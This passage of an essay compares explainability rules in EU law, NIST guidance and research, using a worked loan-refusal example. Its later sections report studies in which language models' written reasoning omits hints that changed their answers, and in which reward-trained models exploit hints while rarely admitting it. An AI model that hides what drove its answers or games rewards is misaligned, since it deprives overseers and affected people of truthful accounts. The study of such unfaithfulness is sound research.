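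Article 86 also lets people ask for an explanation from the organisation that turned them down. CK's claim was against a credit assessment company she had not dealt with. Under Article 86, she could have asked the phone operator why it refused her a contract. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation that had campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. If the courts accept this, and read "meaningful" as the Court of Justice did in CK's case, deployers will have to give reasons that people can act on. Some officials already expect requests. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) has a section on how businesses should respond to them.

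On the opposite reading, Article 86 adds little. It does not apply where the GDPR already entitles people to an explanation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on the score. The GDPR therefore already covers some decisions that involve a person. Article 86 would then apply only to decisions in which the human contribution was substantial and the system was on the Annex III list.

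Even for those, the deployer has to explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which may not include how the model arrived at its output. The deployer may not know this, because the hospital bought its software and depends on what the provider told it under Article 13, which requires some information only "where applicable". Article 86 gives the hospital no right to demand more from the provider.

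Enforcement is also weaker. Under the Act, the breaches that carry the €15 million fine include those of providers' duties and of deployers' duties under Article 26, but not those of Article 86. So in most cases each country decides how to penalise a deployer that refuses to explain. The exception is systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, for which a breach of any applicable provision can lead to a fine.

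The first reading fits the article's purpose better, because a right to an explanation that nobody could use would be pointless, and recital 171 links the explanation to exercising other rights. But unless a court rules otherwise, many people will probably receive only what the second reading requires, because a deployer that wants to say as little as possible can find support in the article's wording.

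### The standards that should supply the detail

The legislators deliberately kept phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" general and left the detail to technical standards. A standard could, for instance, set out how to test whether overseers interpret a system's output correctly. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows that standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the provider's system meets the corresponding requirements of the Act unless someone shows otherwise.

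CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, which concerns how a provider organises its work. The rest were still in development.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists the documents that matter most for explanations. Those numbered prEN 18229 are parts of a planned European standard called the "AI trustworthiness framework", while ISO/IEC TS 6254 is a separate international specification:

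| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent to national members for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Explainability and interpretability | Published |

The date for the logging part comes from the draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Providers therefore have no finished European standard for testing an explanation, and they will not know whether the transparency part contains such a test until the text is settled.

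The international specification, TS 6254, is further along. It describes methods of explanation and gives guidance on which suit the aims of different audiences. This can help a developer choose a method, but it does not provide a pass-or-fail test. Following the specification also does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because only harmonised European standards can do that.

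CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up their work on AI standards. Normally, national members comment on a draft in an "enquiry" and later vote formally on the revised text. Under an exceptional measure that CEN and CENELEC (2025) describe, AI standards can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and CEN and CENELEC will address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a consumer group pointed out during the enquiry that a draft on transparency had no test of faithfulness, the first version could still be published without one.

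Even good standards would not cover the explanation given to the person affected. The areas listed in the European Commission's *General FAQ* include transparency for the *users* of AI systems and human oversight, which correspond to Articles 13 and 14, but not the explanation a deployer gives to a rejected applicant. The courts will therefore probably have to develop the standard for Article 86 case by case.

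### When the duties apply

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were delayed and national authorities were appointed late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the articles were due to apply.

| Date | What applies |
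|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, formally including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13 and 14 for Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 13 and 14 for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The Omnibus does not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14. Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave its starting date as 2 August 2026, and that date seems to stand. But the article's right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027.

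The Omnibus also contains a transitional rule for older systems. If a system was on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act binds its provider and deployer only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Act's ban on certain practices still applies, and public authorities' systems must comply by 2030. Every Annex III system in use in December 2026 counts as an older system. Read literally, the rule means Article 86 is in force but does not yet oblige any deployer to explain anything. No amendment states this explicitly, and a court might disagree, since the legislators could have postponed Article 86 and did not.

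The transitional rule protects a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. A provider that sold one copy of its recruitment software before December 2027 could therefore go on selling the same design afterwards without meeting Article 13 or 14. How long this lasts depends largely on what counts as a significant change, because developers often retrain and update their models. If authorities decide that routine retraining doesn't count, a private employer could be using such software well into the 2030s without owing applicants an explanation under the Act.

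Guidance from the Commission might clear up some of these points. The Omnibus keeps the Commission's task of writing guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include Articles 13 and 14, and on deployers' duties under Article 26, but that task does not cover Article 86. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover which systems count as high-risk. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* are about Article 50, so despite their title they do not deal with explaining decisions.

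In the meantime, people have to rely on the GDPR. Someone refused a phone contract because of an automated score can demand an explanation now and expect an answer within a month. A job applicant rejected by a recruiter who looked at a score may have to wait years for a similar right, unless she can show that the recruiter relied heavily on the score.

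## Testing one loan refusal against each framework

The frameworks are easier to compare on a single case. The following one is imaginary and small enough to check by hand. A lender gives each applicant a score:

s = 2I − 3D − P

*I* is income, *D* is debt and *P* is the risk that the lender attaches to the applicant's postcode, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The lender approves scores of zero or above. One applicant has an income of 0.5, debts of 0.6 and a postcode risk of 0.4. Her score is 1.0 − 1.8 − 0.4 = −1.2, so the lender turns her down.

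The lender could send her either of two short, plausible letters. Explanation A is "We refused your application because of your debts." Explanation B is "We refused your application because your income is low."

### Checking the two explanations

A tester can set each input to zero in turn and score the application again:

| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | Refusal |
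| No debt | 0.6 | Approval |
| No income | −2.2 | Refusal |
| No postcode risk | −0.8 | Refusal |

Only removing the debt reverses the decision, so A passes and B fails. Her income actually added a point to her score.

Setting her income to zero is a slightly unfair test of B, which gives *low* income as the reason, because it makes her income even lower. A fairer test is to raise her income to the maximum, 1.0. She would then score −0.2, and the lender would still refuse her. If her debts had been 0.2, she would have scored exactly zero and got the loan.

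The result of such a test can also depend on what the tester compares her with. Suppose a typical successful applicant has an income of 0.9, debts of 0.3 and a postcode risk of 0.2, which gives a score of 0.7. Compared with that person, she loses 0.9 points for her debts, 0.8 for her income and 0.2 for her postcode. A letter that mentioned both debt and income would then be fair. B would still be wrong, because it gives income as the only reason and she would have been refused at any income. A lender that reports how much each factor mattered should therefore say what comparison it used.

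### Whether A may leave out the postcode

Explanation A is correct for this decision even though it omits the postcode, because the lender would have refused the applicant whatever her postcode. Phillips and colleagues accept that a simple explanation may lack "nuances" that matter only to some audiences, such as experts on the system.

The omission could still cost her money. Suppose she relies on A, pays her debts down to 0.3 and applies again. She now scores −0.3. Without the postcode she would score 0.1, so the postcode, which A left out, now determines the outcome.

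The postcode is also the factor she is most likely to want to challenge, because where people live is often correlated with their ethnicity. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that post hoc methods can hide discrimination because they divide influence between a protected trait and its proxies according to how closely they are correlated, not what each one caused.

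A sensible rule would require a letter to mention any factor that could still decide the outcome after the applicant had dealt with the others listed. Under that rule, A would have to mention the postcode.

### A clearer explanation that teaches less

Suppose the lender tests letters A and B on two groups of applicants, with each group reading one letter. Readers rate B 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and A 3.8. Each person then predicts the lender's decisions on ten other applications. Readers of A get eight right on average, and readers of B get five.

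This could easily happen. Most people expect low earners to have trouble borrowing, and Nannini and colleagues cite research in which explanations deceived people by sounding factual and fitting what they already believed. But B gives its readers the wrong rule. Those readers would expect the lender to approve someone with an income of 0.9, debts of 0.7 and a postcode risk of 0.3, who scores −0.6. They would also expect it to refuse someone with an income of 0.3, no debts and a postcode risk of 0.2, who scores 0.4.

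A lender that measured only clarity would choose B.

### Which frameworks would rule out B

**DARPA's measures.** B would do well on the satisfaction questionnaire. But the programme also assessed whether explanations improved what Gunning and Aha call "user understanding", and it defines an explainable system partly as one that conveys how it will behave in future. An evaluator would reject B because its readers do clearly worse than A's on the prediction task, not because it is false. If nearly every low earner who applied also had large debts, B's readers would predict well and B would pass despite being false.

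Under the EU guidelines, the applicant should be able to demand a "suitable explanation". The expert group wanted people to be able to contest decisions, and a false reason doesn't help them do that, so the better reading excludes B. But the group did not define "suitable", and a lender could argue that a clear letter qualifies. ALTAI, the group's assessment list, is weaker. A lender that had sent B could answer yes to the question of whether it had explained the decision, and the list's surveys of people's understanding would favour B over A.

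**NIST's four principles.** B is an explanation and people find it easy to follow, so it meets two of the principles. It fails Explanation Accuracy, which Phillips and colleagues say requires an explanation that "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" or accurately reflects the system's process. B misdescribes both the reason and the process.

**The NIST framework and its Playbook.** Under MEASURE 2.9, the lender's model should be "explained, validated, and documented". The lender can validate its formula against repayment records and still send B. The Playbook suggests testing explanations for fidelity. B would fail such a test, but the lender does not have to run one. The suggestion may also change, since NIST will update the Playbook after it revises the framework, according to a notice on the Playbook's *Measure* page.

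**European law.** If the lender's software decides alone, the GDPR entitles the applicant to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". B is unlawful because it gives a principle the lender did not apply. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how, so A would probably fall short too unless it mentioned the postcode. A better letter would say: "Your debts took 1.8 points off your score and your postcode took off 0.4. Your income added 1.0. We would have approved you if your debts had been a third of what they are."

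If a loan officer makes the decision using the score, the applicant would have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers credit scoring. The lender would have to explain the "main elements of the decision" to her, but the reason B gives for the refusal is something that counted in her favour. This should be a breach, although the article does not yet seem to bind lenders whose systems are already in use.

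| Text | Does it rule out B? | What decides it | May A omit the postcode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's measures | Yes in this case, but not if B's readers predict well | The prediction task | Yes, unless predictions suffer |
| EU guidelines | Arguably | "Suitable explanation" | Unclear |
| ALTAI | No | "Did you explain the decision(s)" | Yes |
| NIST's four principles | Yes | "Correctly reflects the reason" | Yes, for some audiences |
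| NIST framework | No | "Validated" applies to the model | Yes |
| NIST Playbook | Yes, if the lender tests for fidelity | "Fidelity" | Depends on the test |
| GDPR | Yes, for fully automated decisions | "Actually applied" | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably, once it binds the lender | "Main elements of the decision" | Probably |

The clearest results come from a few words about truth. Neither "correctly reflects" nor "actually applied" involves a formula or a pass mark.

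### When nobody can read the formula

Many lenders do not have a formula like this one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Indian central bank's Fair Practices Code requires lenders to give the main reason or reasons for a refusal in writing. A bank whose model combines several hundred decision trees has no simple weights to quote. It could report the factor that a post hoc method ranks highest, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer makes up afterwards.

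*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) identifies LIME and SHAP as the post hoc methods that credit scoring researchers study most. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction into contributions from each input. LIME makes slightly altered versions of the refused application, fits a simple model to the black box's scores for them, and presents the simple model's weights as the explanation.

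Testers can measure the stand-in's fidelity by how often it gives the same answer as the black box, but a stand-in with high fidelity can still give a false explanation. If the lender's low earners nearly always have large debts, a stand-in that uses only income might match 92% of the lender's decisions, and it would support explanation B. To detect the error, testers need applications that break the pattern, such as one from a low earner with no debts. Few real applications do, so testers have to invent them.

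A dishonest lender can build a model that recognises invented applications and treats them differently from real ones. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that both SHAP and LIME are vulnerable to this.

Another approach is to retrain the model without the factors listed as important in the explanation and measure how much its performance drops. Only someone with access to the model and its training data can do this, which excludes the applicant and most outside researchers.

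*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that no method limited to inputs and outputs can close the gap between an explanation and the model's real reasoning, but this is too strong for very simple models. If the lender returned scores for test applications, four well-chosen applications would be enough to reveal every weight in its formula. If the model used hundreds of decision trees instead, no practical number of queries would be enough. For such cases, the paper recommends using an interpretable model, having auditors inspect the model's internals, or accepting that testing from outside cannot certify a model as fair.

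### Methods that disagree about the same decision

A lender that tries several explanation methods may find that one supports A and another supports B. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting towards approval.

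The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four sets of data. One contained 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 facts about each. Another contained 4,937 American defendants with seven facts about each. One of their measures is the share of top factors that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of factors in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

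If *k* is 1, A and B have an agreement of zero, because one lists debt and the other income.

For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Agreement on the top five factors looked better, but this means little because any two lists of five chosen from seven factors share at least three, so the measure could not fall below 0.6. The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.

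Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. A common method called the gradient measures how much the score moves when an input changes slightly. For the lender's formula, the gradient is always 2 for income, −3 for debt and −1 for postcode risk, so debt matters most for every applicant. Another method multiplies these numbers by the applicant's own figures. For someone with an income of 0.2, debts of 0.1 and a postcode risk of 0.9, the results are 0.4, −0.3 and −0.9, so the postcode matters most. Both methods are correct, but only the second shows how much each input contributed to that person's score. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods consistently disagreed on the defendants' data.

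The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 students, academics and engineers, with more worrying results. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A lender with conflicting explanations could choose the one that suits it.

The study is now more than four years old, but *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* still describes LIME and SHAP as widely deployed in finance, and notes that LIME can explain the same decision differently from one run to the next. SHAP was the more stable of the two in tests in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites a finding that both become less stable on credit data when one outcome is much rarer than the other, which is common in lending because most borrowers repay. The paper's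 approach avoids the problem by turning interpretable equations into readable rules.

### Methods that hardly respond to the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether methods that highlight the important parts of an image produce different highlights when the model changes.

In one experiment, they took a trained network and replaced its learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until none were left. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. In both cases, a faithful method's highlights should change greatly.

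Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same highlights however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Their pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. The gradient and GradCAM passed the test. Two other methods gave mixed results. Their pictures still showed the outline of a bird after much of the scrambling, so someone judging by eye would probably not have noticed that the numbers behind the pictures had changed completely.

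A tester can apply a similar test to the lender's formula by swapping the weights, so that s = −I + 2D − 3P. The same applicant now scores −0.5, and removing the postcode would raise her score to 0.7, so the correct reason for the refusal is now her postcode. If a tool still reported her debts, its reasons would not be based on the formula, and its earlier answer, A, would have been right only by luck.

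Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image network, and the highlights changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network. But an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong, so passing is only a minimum requirement. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also questioned the test itself, finding that the results depend on the images and the task. In a modified version with several objects in each picture, a form of Guided Backpropagation passed.

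### Explanations that win acceptance for wrong answers

A false explanation does more harm if it persuades people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* reports experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. This finding is directly relevant to explanation B.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, and others answered 20 practice questions for the American law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as people, which left room for each to correct the other. Most earlier studies had not left that room.

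On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence got 89%. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI made no significant difference, at 88%. This average combines two opposite effects, because explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened on the law school questions. On the book reviews, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so people may have learned to rely on it less.

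No software could generate good explanations for the law school questions, so one of the researchers prepared a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Much like explanation B, these arguments were fluent and plausible but had no connection to how the AI had reached its answer.

When the AI gave one of these arguments, and added a counter-argument if it was unsure, 63% of participants called its help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. But the participants who saw the arguments were not significantly more accurate. A loan officer who reads a persuasive reason for a mistaken refusal might be similarly satisfied and let the refusal stand.

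### The 2023 review of EU, US and UK policy

Nannini, Balayn and Smith examined whether governments had taken account of research like this. They collected official strategies, reports, laws and technical standards from 2018 onwards, looked for common themes, and compared those themes with research on what explanation methods can do and how people use them. An appendix lists 32 policy documents, with a separate table of standards.

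Nannini and colleagues concluded that policies are often based on "coarse notions" of explanation and treat explainability as something a developer can simply add. Suitable methods may not exist for a given system, they write, and those that do can be inaccurate or inconsistent. Most research covers only the technical side of explanation, although policies also call for organisations to explain purposes and design choices.

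NIST is a good example of the gap. The review praises the depth of NIST's two 2021 reports but finds that little of that work reached the 2023 framework. The loan case supports this finding, because B fails under the four principles but passes under the framework.

The review makes four recommendations:

- Policies should define their terms, including who counts as an "end-user". In the loan case, this could mean the officer who reads the score or the applicant who gets the letter.
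- They should be flexible enough to keep up with research but specific enough to enforce.
- Researchers should work on the kinds of explanation that policies need, not only on technical methods.
- Governments should prepare for generative AI, whose explanations may not be factual.

The second recommendation is the hardest to follow, and the review does not include model wording that would achieve both aims. Its findings on the EU are also out of date. The review found no clear requirements in the AI Act or the GDPR for explaining systems to end users, which is no longer true of the GDPR. It covers a November 2022 draft of the AI Act, which predates both the right to an explanation in Article 86 and the 2025 ruling on the GDPR.

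### The case for open wording

One serious defence of the vague wording is that an explanation suited to one audience may be useless to another, as Gilpin and colleagues argue. NIST likewise notes that a developer may see the characteristics of trustworthy AI differently from a deployer. A legal test designed for the auditor could leave the applicant with an accurate table she cannot understand.

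The science is also unsettled. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, listed 27 open problems in the field and wrote that it was still unclear how to evaluate explanation methods. If a government had written the scrambling test into law in 2018, it would have banned Guided Backpropagation for failing it. Three years later, researchers found that the test's results depend on the task.

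The strongest argument is that organisations can game any fixed measure. Suppose the law required lenders to report every factor whose removal would reverse a refusal. A lender could replace debt in its formula with three nearly identical measures of debt, each with a weight of −1. The applicant's score would still be −1.2, but removing any one of the three would raise it only to −0.6, so the lender could report that no single factor had decided her case. A rule requiring several explanation methods to agree would not be safe either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that the methods agree more, and methods that agree can all be wrong.

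Vague requirements can also become stricter over time. The GDPR's vague phrase "meaningful information" allowed the Court of Justice to set the strictest standard in the comparison.

These are good arguments against a single compulsory measure, but not against requiring explanations to be true. No audience is better off with explanation B. Researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness in complicated models, but a law can prohibit false reasons before they agree. A sensible law would require an explanation to give the factors that drove the decision, and require the organisation to publish how it checked this and what it found. It could leave the choice of method open. A lender that split debt into three measures would then have trouble defending its report, because an auditor could remove all three together.

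The wait for a court ruling is also a drawback. The GDPR had applied for almost seven years before the Court of Justice settled what "meaningful information" required.

### A proposal to measure explanations in use

One recent proposal would measure how well a system's explanations hold up from week to week. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, defines an "Explainability Debt Score", the share of decisions that the system cannot explain to a set standard. Each explanation gets a quality score:

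Q = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Confidence is how much of the prediction SHAP attributes to the eight most important factors. Agreement is how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the factors. Stability is how little the explanations of similar decisions change from week to week. An explanation that scores below 0.75 counts towards the debt.

Pathak applied this to a weekly sample of 500 decisions from a system that checks 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud. The system's accuracy stayed at about 98% for a year, while the share of decisions without a good enough explanation rose from 11% to 23%. Most of the problem was in transactions above $10,000. The lender would learn more from checking real decisions every week than from testing its explanations once before launch, and it should look separately at the decisions that matter most.

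There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Pathak reports that the score rose by 0.008 a week and that this trend predicted a breach of the 0.25 limit six months ahead. But that rate would add about 0.41 in a year, not 0.12, and the final score of 0.23 is below the limit. Large transactions make up only 12% of the volume, yet their failures supposedly equal 18% of all decisions. The sample deliberately included a higher share of large transactions, which may explain the mismatch, but in that case the overall score does not describe the whole system.

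Several of the legal claims also look wrong. Pathak writes that Article 13 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires high-risk systems to explain individual decisions on demand, to regulators or the people affected. The EU postponed Article 13 until December 2027 at the earliest. The article is about giving deployers enough information to interpret a system's output, as Pathak acknowledges when summarising the law. Affected people's right to an explanation is in Article 86, and the recital explaining it is 171, not 47 as Pathak writes. The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so the system in the case study may not be high-risk. A good score would therefore not show that a company had complied with Article 13.

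The score also does not directly test whether an explanation is true. If SHAP and LIME both ranked income first every week, explanation B could score well. Pathak concedes that a company might improve its score without improving its governance, and leaves this for future research. The lender could keep the weekly sample and use a simpler measure. For each refusal, it would change the factor given in the letter, run the application through the model again, and count how often the decision changed.

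## Explanations written by language models

The lender's formula produces only a score, so a person has to write the letter, but a language model can produce both. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. If a user asks one to explain its answer, it generates the explanation in the same way.

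Suppose a college uses a language model to mark entrance essays out of 20, and one essay gets 9. When the student asks why, the model writes, "The essay makes a clear argument but quotes the novel only once." This is true of the essay, but the file the college gave the model also contained a teacher's note, "Looks like a 9 to me". When the college deletes the note and runs the essay again, it gets 14, so the model's explanation gave the wrong reason for the mark.

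The official frameworks were designed mainly for classifiers and decision systems, which take work to explain. DARPA funded eleven teams to build systems that could produce explanations. A language model can produce one on request, in plain words suited to the reader, so a rule that only requires a readable explanation would exclude almost no language models. The main question is then whether the explanation is faithful to how the model produced its output.

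Checking is also harder than for the lender's three-input formula. The college's model receives an essay, marking instructions and a file of notes, and any phrase in them might affect the mark.

### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

The student's explanation came after the mark, so it cannot have influenced the mark. Developers train many newer systems, called "reasoning models", to write out their working, or "chain of thought", before they answer. The model predicts each new word from all the text so far, including its own working, so the working can change the answer. This makes the working better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards.

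The working is still incomplete evidence, because the network does a great deal of calculation for every word and none of it is written out. The teacher's note could lower the mark without appearing in the working.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning probably did not produce it. Lanham and colleagues found that the reasoning influenced the answer much more on some tasks than on others, so a good result on arithmetic would be weak evidence about essays.

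### NIST's Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) adapts its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST uses "confabulation" to mean false content that a system presents confidently. It warns that outputs may include "confabulated logic or citations" that purport to justify an answer and lead people to trust the system when they shouldn't.

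NIST gives the example of a model that lists logical steps towards a wrong answer. As with the wolf classifier, false reasons are harder to notice when the answer looks right.

For MEASURE 2.9, the framework's outcome on explaining the model, the Profile suggests documenting details such as the model's training data, design and limitations. It also suggests applying explanation methods and documenting the results. These methods include counterfactual prompts, in which a tester changes the input and compares the outputs, and occlusion, in which the tester deletes parts of the input.

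Either of these would have shown that the teacher's note affected the mark. But the Profile does not suggest comparing the results with the model's own explanation, so the college could record that the note had changed the mark and still send out the sentence about quotations. A careful reader might make the comparison anyway, because NIST names confabulation as the risk that this action addresses.

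The gap exists partly because the working group behind the Profile concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. NIST says future versions will cover more. The Profile also suggests showing that each measure used before release captures what it is meant to, which would rule out a student satisfaction survey as evidence of faithfulness.

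### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The company that makes such a model therefore has different duties from a company that uses it to build, for example, a tool for marking essays.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It does not have to explain individual outputs. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the technical documentation must include the rationale for key design choices, but this means the developer's reasons for building the model as it did. The European Commission's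 *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information for companies that build on the model, such as its intended tasks, licence and the type of data used to develop it, but does not mention explanations.

A company building an essay marker could argue that the Act entitles it to know if a model's stated reasons are often false. The information it receives must give it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act. Often giving false reasons is an important limitation, and a company that has to help colleges interpret marks would need to know about it. This reading is reasonable, but the model's maker could easily use the minimum list to argue for a narrower one. Models released under open-source licences are exempt from both documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from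 the most capable models.

### The code of practice

Model makers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement was to begin a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's transparency chapter provides a form for the documentation. Its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission.

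That chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu publishes in full, is the only one of these texts that names the problem directly. One of its examples of measures that make a model safer is removing training data that might lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". The measure does not include a way to tell whether a trace is faithful.

Companies that sign the code give independent evaluators access to the model's chains of thought, where these exist. Evaluation teams also get access to the model's internal activity where appropriate. A company's report to the Commission's AI Office should cover major changes that affect safety measures, such as the chain of thought becoming harder to read. A readable chain of thought can still leave out what decided the answer.

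The chapter is meant to prevent disasters such as large cyber-attacks and the loss of human control over AI. An evaluator looking for signs of these risks has no particular reason to check how a model marks essays.

### Slipping a hint into the question

Researchers have developed a simple way to catch written reasoning that leaves out something important. It has four steps:

- They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
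- They ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in biology believes the answer is C."
- They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint is the only thing that changed, so it probably caused the switch.
- They read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it acknowledges the hint.

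faithfulness rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether two reasoning models mentioned hints that had changed their answers. According to Young, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in its reasoning 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length does not show that reasoning is complete. In a further experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward used them more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

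Young repeated the test in 2026 on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions, from general knowledge to graduate-level science, and all of his hints pointed to wrong answers. When given any of the five kinds of hint that were in words, the models switched to the hinted answer about a third of the time, in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

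| Content of the hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag labelled "answer key" contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The teacher's note in the college's file most resembles the professor's opinion, which the reasoning left out almost half the time.

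### How much the rates depend on the method

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1, one of the models from the 2025 study, was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. This difference does not show that models became much more faithful in a year. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgment was broader, and the model may have changed.

The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on how acknowledgment is defined. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He also tried a method that first searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9% by the first method and 97.3% by the second. A model might write, "The professor says C, but I will work it out independently," and then choose C. A word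 search counts that sentence as an acknowledgment, although the sentence denies the influence that the experiment detected. Young did not have people label a sample of cases to check which method was more accurate.

Some switches may also be due to chance. Young's sixth kind of hint only changed the order of the options, yet 186 switches to the target answer followed it. If a similar number of the 650 switches after the "earlier conversation" hint were unrelated to it, the true rate for that hint would be nearer 50% than 35.5%. Chance matters much less for the other four hints, which caused many more switches.

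The tests may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints, because the hints they use are wrong or improper. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A college that tested its essay marker only with misleading notes could greatly overestimate how often the model discloses a note.

The final answer shown to the user may be less informative than the reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a final answer to a multiple-choice question may be only a letter and a line of explanation, which leaves no room to mention the hint. The gap still matters because the college would probably send the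 student only the final answer.

### Whether leaving out the hint makes reasoning unfaithful

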